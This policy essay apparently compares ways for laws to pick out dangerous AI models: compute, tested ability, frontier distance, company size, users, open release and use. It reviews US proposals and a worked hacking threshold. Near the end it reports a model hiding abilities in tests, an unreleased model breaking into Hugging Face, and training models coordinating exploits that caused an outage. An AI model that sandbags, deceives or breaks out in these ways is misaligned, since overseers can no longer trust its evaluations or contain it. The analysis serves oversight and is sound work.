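A relative threshold covers cheaper models less well than a fixed one. Suppose the largest training run grows 4-fold a year, while the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold a year, the slowest of the estimates that Barnett cites. Suppose also that a model exactly at this year's threshold has some dangerous ability. Next year, a developer could build an equally capable model with a twelfth of the compute needed to reach the new threshold. The year after, the developer would need less than a hundredth of that year's threshold. A relative threshold is therefore suitable for identifying the leading developers, but it should not be the only rule for an ability that remains dangerous after those developers have surpassed it.

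### What the thresholds were meant to do

The Commission wrote in its 2024 explanation that the EU threshold should "single out the most advanced models". By that standard, the threshold did not fail when it missed Kimi K2.5, because the best closed models scored about six points higher on the ECI when Moonshot released it. GPT-5 probably fell below a 10^26 threshold, which is harder to excuse, though SB 53 was not yet law when GPT-5 came out and OpenAI's later models may well have passed that threshold.

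Heim and Koessler want a threshold to help regulators see the risks and to make companies spend enough on understanding them. A threshold that covers only the leading developers can achieve much of this. If those developers must test for a dangerous ability, governments may learn about it several months before cheaper models have it. The threshold only has to be approximately right, because its purpose is to start an investigation, and a company flagged by mistake has to do some paperwork and testing.

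Compute thresholds become a problem once a frontier model has revealed a danger. In April 2026, Anthropic's tests showed how well Claude Mythos Preview could hack, and open-weight models with similar skills followed within months. By then it was more useful to know whether a new model had those skills than how much compute the developer had used to train it, which is all a compute threshold measures. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and expect other laws to deal with part of the problem. But ordinary criminal law applies mainly to the person who misuses a model, and it doesn't require anyone to test the model before release.

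The EU's power to designate models could fill some of this gap, but the Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" complicates this. The term means abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission's guidelines state that this level is not fixed. The developer of a new model as capable as Mythos Preview could therefore argue that its model no longer belongs in the class because better ones now exist. That argument would become stronger as the frontier advanced, even though the model's ability to attack a hospital's network had not changed.

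## What else can a legal threshold measure, and where should it be set?

A law can select AI models by what they can do, how close they are to the frontier, who made them, how many people use them, whether anyone can download them, or what people do with them. For the gravest harms, tested ability is the best of these measures, because a model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous whatever it costs and whoever made it. Ability tests help little against fraud or careless use of hiring software, and rules about use work better there. The hardest case is a cheap open-weight model that has crossed an ability threshold, because most of the remaining protection has to come from outside the model.

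### Tested dangerous ability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already set ability thresholds for themselves in published safety frameworks. OpenAI's "High" category for biology is one example.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It recommends pairing each threshold for a model's danger with one for the company's safeguards. If a model reaches a certain level of danger, the safeguards must reach a matching level of effectiveness, or the company should pause development or release. On 65 weighted criteria, Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every point from its competitors would score 54%. These scores measure only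 written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written.

The frameworks are weakest where a law would need them to be precise. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they accept, and many thresholds use words like "severe" without a measurable condition. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a court would struggle to decide whether a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Voluntary frameworks don't bind companies that haven't written one, and The Next Web reports that Z.ai published none for GLM-5.2.

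### Distance from the frontier

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors with access to confidential information to check the leading developers' safety claims. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months.

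This kind of threshold measures ability directly, and nobody has to update it as models improve. It would include the best open-weight models and many small closed ones. GPT-5.4 nano was eleven months behind on the ECI when OpenAI released it in March 2026, so it would have counted as frontier AI for about a month. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fifteen months behind at release, would never have counted.

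The number of models covered also depends on the pace of progress. If the frontier slowed from 14 ECI points a year to four, then after a year the threshold would be only four points below the best model, and open-weight models that stayed eight points behind would no longer be covered. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and note that their definition also misses models with a narrow dangerous ability but poor general scores. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks, so that a model meeting any one of them would be covered.

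### Company size, users, release and use

Ball and Ramakrishnan's Carnegie paper proposed "entity-based" regulation, which applies to large developers as organisations and covers everything they build. The $500 million revenue test in California's law is a partial example. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, describes this approach as a way to make companies review changes that a test of the original model would miss, such as a new scaffold or much longer reasoning. It can also cover models that a company uses only internally. But the paper warns that the approach works poorly for open-weight models and scattered development, that licensing may protect incumbents from competition, and that companies may treat it as paperwork. Entity-based rules would also exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply.

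A legal threshold can also be based on the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and under the AI Act the Commission can consider a model's user numbers when deciding whether to designate it as a systemic risk. Counting users makes sense for political persuasion and companion chatbots, where total harm grows with the audience. It is less useful for cyberattacks, because a single user can carry one out. It also doesn't work for models that people download, because nobody can count their users.

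Lawmakers disagree about whether rules should be looser or stricter for openly released models. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted by The Next Web, wants more caution with open models and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". In SaferAI's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers couldn't finish the cyber benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing. Publishing a model's parameters affects which safeguards will work but doesn't make the model more capable, so open release is a better guide to a developer's duties than to whether the model needs examining.

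Rules about use apply regardless of the model's ability. The AI Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, and California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Such rules cover a CV screener whether it runs on a 7-billion-parameter model or a frontier model. They have little effect on criminals who haven't been caught, but they don't become outdated when a cheaper model appears.

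### Whom the American proposals would cover

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, bases its threshold on hacking ability. Officials run classified tests, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

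In practice, the reviews seem to leave out a large share of the most capable hacking models. Three people familiar with the policy told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026) that it would not apply to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which summarises American press reports, adds that the reviews are for closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, though open-weight models might be included later if their abilities jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 in simulated attacks, would therefore be exempt both as an open model and as a Chinese one. Officials could hardly have compelled Moonshot to take part in a voluntary American review, but they could easily have invited American open-weight developers, which are also exempt.

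The details remain uncertain because the White House has kept the framework secret. It finalised the text in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unanswered. Stan (2026) objects in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

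Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July, would require developers to give the NSA access to any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that a new board at the standards agency NIST would choose the tests and reassess them periodically. Developers would have to provide a working copy at least 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. They wouldn't need the government's approval or have to fix anything the NSA found. The law firm thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

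Anthropic's proposal, published in June, combines compute with company size. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. These models would need independent safety tests, according to Quartz (2026), and the government could block dangerous releases. The Next Web adds that civil penalties would depend on a company's worldwide annual revenue and increase with repeated violations.

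The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, also sets a threshold for company size. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft defines a frontier developer partly by revenue and would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would reach furthest. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is hacking into computers by bypassing restrictions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping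 to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw models already in use, because the bill's sponsors say today's models can hack computers and automate research. Casar has said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. But the banned traits, as reported, have no minimum level, so the ban could extend well below the frontier. In 2024, emails written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet tricked about half their recipients into clicking a link, which is a form of deceiving humans. The ban also covers possession, so someone with an old open-weight model on a laptop might be breaking the law.

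### Four models and ten rules

The table applies these thresholds to four models in December 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna is a small closed model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is a large open-weight one. The hypothetical scam model is a copy of gpt-oss-20b that a criminal gang has fine-tuned to write to victims. Evo 2 is the specialised biological model trained on DNA.

| Does the rule cover it? | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Scam model | Evo 2 |
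|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested ability to help cause a catastrophe | Depends on its results | Yes, if the threshold is near Mythos 5's hacking ability | No | Only with a test made for such models |
| No more than a year behind the frontier | Yes, until about February | Yes | No | No |
| Developer's revenue above $500 million | Yes | Depends on Moonshot's revenue | No | No |
| Very large number of users | Probably | Hard to count | No | No |
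| Open release | No | Yes | The original model only | Yes |
| High-risk or criminal use | Depends on the customer | Depends on the user | Yes | Depends on the user |
| White House reviews | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Warner's bill | Depends on its results | Probably | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Anthropic's June proposal | If above 10^25 FLOP | If above the compute and size limits | No | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Probably | Probably | Possibly, for deceiving humans | Possibly, for help with weapons |

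Among the American proposals, only the Sanders–Casar bill might cover all four, by covering a large share of all AI models. Almost no rules except those about use would cover the scam model, which is reasonable, since the crime is fraud and the gang would never submit its model for testing. Evo 2 needs its own biological test. A government that wants to deal with all these cases therefore needs several rules.

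### Drawing a line for hacking

An ability threshold should start with a particular harm and a particular kind of attacker. CSIS recommends measuring how much closer a model brings that attacker to causing the harm, which obstacle it removes, and which obstacles remain. For example, a usable threshold would be that a model enables someone with ordinary computer skills to take over the network of a small company that follows basic security guidance. "Cyber risk" is too vague, since it includes writing a phishing email.

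The test should resemble that harm as closely as possible. A simulated network with working defences, like the British institute's Doing Life range, shows whether the model can complete the attack, while a written exam would show only whether it knows about hacking. Testers should turn off any filters and give the model good tools, because a serious attacker would try to do the same.

Next, the regulator has to decide what success rate is too high, which is a judgement about acceptable risk that testing can't settle. If each run on Doing Life costs about $42, a model that succeeds 10% of the time would need ten runs on average, or $420 per network. At 1%, the cost would still be only $4,200. But failed attempts can alert a real victim, so a 1% success rate is less useful to an attacker than the cost alone suggests. Suppose the regulator chooses 10%.

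The threshold also determines how many runs the testers need. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row 35% of the time. The table shows how many failures in a row would rule out a given success rate with 95% confidence, assuming the runs are independent.

| Success rate to rule out | Chance of ten failures in a row | Failures needed | Cost at $42 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
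| 10% | 35% | 29 | $1,200 |
| 3% | 74% | 99 | $4,200 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 | $12,600 |

The regulator then needs a safety margin, because users will find ways to get more out of a model after the test. Goemans and colleagues cite a new way of combining repeated answers that let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. If better scaffolds and fine-tuning could triple a model's success rate, a regulator who considers a 10% success rate dangerous needs a test threshold of about 3%, which requires 99 runs instead of 29.

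No developer can anticipate every improvement. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an attacker could achieve with given resources and time, such as a criminal group with $100,000 and six months. The margin should be larger for an open-weight model, since its developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. Testers should also fine-tune such a model for the harmful task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

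Finally, the threshold needs regular review. Open-weight models have matched leading models' hacking skills within about four to seven months, so a dangerous ability could appear and spread between yearly reviews. A review every six months, and another after any large jump in ability, would be safer. The threshold might rise if companies had become harder to attack, or fall if attackers had found a better scaffold.

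### No AI, or the models already available?

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. CSIS notes that NIST's guidelines take a similar approach. The estimate depends heavily on whether the model's users are compared with people who have no AI or with people who can already download a similar model.

Suppose that 5% of would-be attackers succeed without AI, and that each new open-weight model raises the success rate by a tenth compared with the best model already available. After ten such releases, 13% succeed, even though each developer could truthfully report that its model had a small effect. Stelling and colleagues found a related weakness in several company frameworks, which measure risk relative to competitors. This could let standards decline across the whole industry.

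A fixed comparison avoids this. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework compares the help a model gives novices in biology with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. But a fixed comparison can lead to pointless restrictions if an equally dangerous model is already free to download.

The two comparisons measure different things, so a regulator should use both. Comparing a model against having no AI, or against the tools of a fixed year, shows whether it has crossed the threshold. Comparing it against available models shows which restrictions would still have an effect. A developer whose model adds little to what is available might escape a ban on release, but it should still have to test the model and report the results, because otherwise the total risk could grow unnoticed.

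### Fixed lines and moving lines

A fixed ability threshold covers more models every year. If a government had set one at Claude Mythos Preview's level of hacking in April 2026, it would have covered one model at first and probably at least two open-weight models by November. If models that run on home graphics cards stay about a year behind the frontier, some of them would pass the threshold in 2027. A few years later, nearly every new general-purpose model might be above it, including those that companies use only to sort email. Duties designed for a handful of rich developers would then apply to thousands of small ones.

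A threshold that moves with the frontier keeps the number of regulated developers manageable but stops covering models that are still dangerous. Under the one-year definition, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would stop counting as frontier AI in about April 2027. People might first be able to run such a model at home at roughly the same time, so the rule would stop applying to these models just as their capabilities became hardest to control.

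Governments can use a moving threshold to decide which companies need auditors and must look for new dangers. For an ability already known to be dangerous, they need a fixed threshold that stays in place until defences have improved enough to make the ability less harmful. To keep compliance affordable, the duties should become lighter as the ability becomes common. The first developer to reach the threshold might need months of testing and strict security for its model's weights, while the five-hundredth might only have to run a standard test and publish the result.

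### When a cheap open model has crossed the line

Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, a legal duty to filter requests would cover only the developer's own service. The government can still require stricter tests before that developer publishes its next model, which may have abilities that the downloaded copies lack.

Hosting companies that rent out very large open-weight models can take on some of the duties. Goemans and colleagues discuss checking customers' identities, scanning for specific kinds of misuse, and looking for unusual computation patterns, such as those produced by searching enormous amounts of code for flaws. They think these methods would work best together, with staff inspecting records only when several warning signs coincide. Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens requests and answers against written rules, could do some of the filtering.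 But privacy law may forbid close monitoring, customers who rent bare chips are harder to monitor, and none of these measures apply to models run on people's own computers.

The remaining measures make the harm itself more difficult, so they work whichever model is used, including one that nobody has tested. In biology, companies that make synthetic DNA can check who is ordering it and whether the sequence is dangerous. A recent experiment that CSIS describes shows why these checks matter. Researchers used AI models to design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria, but they had to make the viruses to find out which designs worked. They synthesised nearly 300 and recovered 16 that were viable.

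American screening rules have gaps. The health department published a screening framework in 2023, but according to CSIS, an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later. The government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen orders carefully, but someone planning an attack could use private money to buy from one that doesn't. CSIS wants the rules to cover private laboratories as well as public ones.

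For hacking, the equivalent is finding and installing fixes faster. The June executive order created the clearinghouse for software flaws and instructs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. McGuireWoods reports that the draft Great American AI Act would authorise grants for the people who maintain critical open-source software and write its fixes, and would require frontier developers to give them controlled access to their models. Both are sensible priorities, because organisations that take a year to install a fix gain little from a few months' delay in a model's release.

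Ordinary criminal law applies no matter how capable the attacker's model is. The executive order makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, under laws written long before these models existed. This priority would cover a scam gang that uses a free model to break into victims' accounts, and nobody would have to measure the model first.

### Costly, gameable and late

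Ability tests vary widely in cost. A hundred runs on a simulated network cost a few thousand dollars once the network exists, while the Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took more than a year. Requiring a trial like that for every biology-capable model would stop small developers from releasing any. It would be more realistic to give every such model a cheap written test, then run a laboratory trial on one representative model at each new level of ability.

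Skilled testers are also scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety testing of frontier AI at specialised organisations. They knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Government institutes in Britain and America have tested open-weight models after release without the developers' help, but by then anyone could download the models.

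Developers can lower a model's score by using a poor scaffold or stopping after a few attempts, and a low score saves them money. Stelling and colleagues mention that a model might also hide a dangerous ability during a test. Publishing the exact test makes cheating easier, because a developer can train a model to fail it. Keeping everything secret, as the White House has done, leaves developers unsure whether the rules apply to them and outsiders unable to tell whether the threshold is sensible. A government could publish the harm it is testing for, the required level and some sample tasks, keep the test questions private, and have independent testers run the test.

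King & Spalding point out that Warner's bill doesn't specify what happens if the NSA hasn't finished testing after 21 days. A test before release may also come too late. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased and was taking a hacking test at the time. Weeks earlier, according to one timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI had found models in training using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits, after they caused an outage. The company fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. A threshold that applies only at release would not have covered any of this, so the largest developers also need rules about how they train and test models internally.
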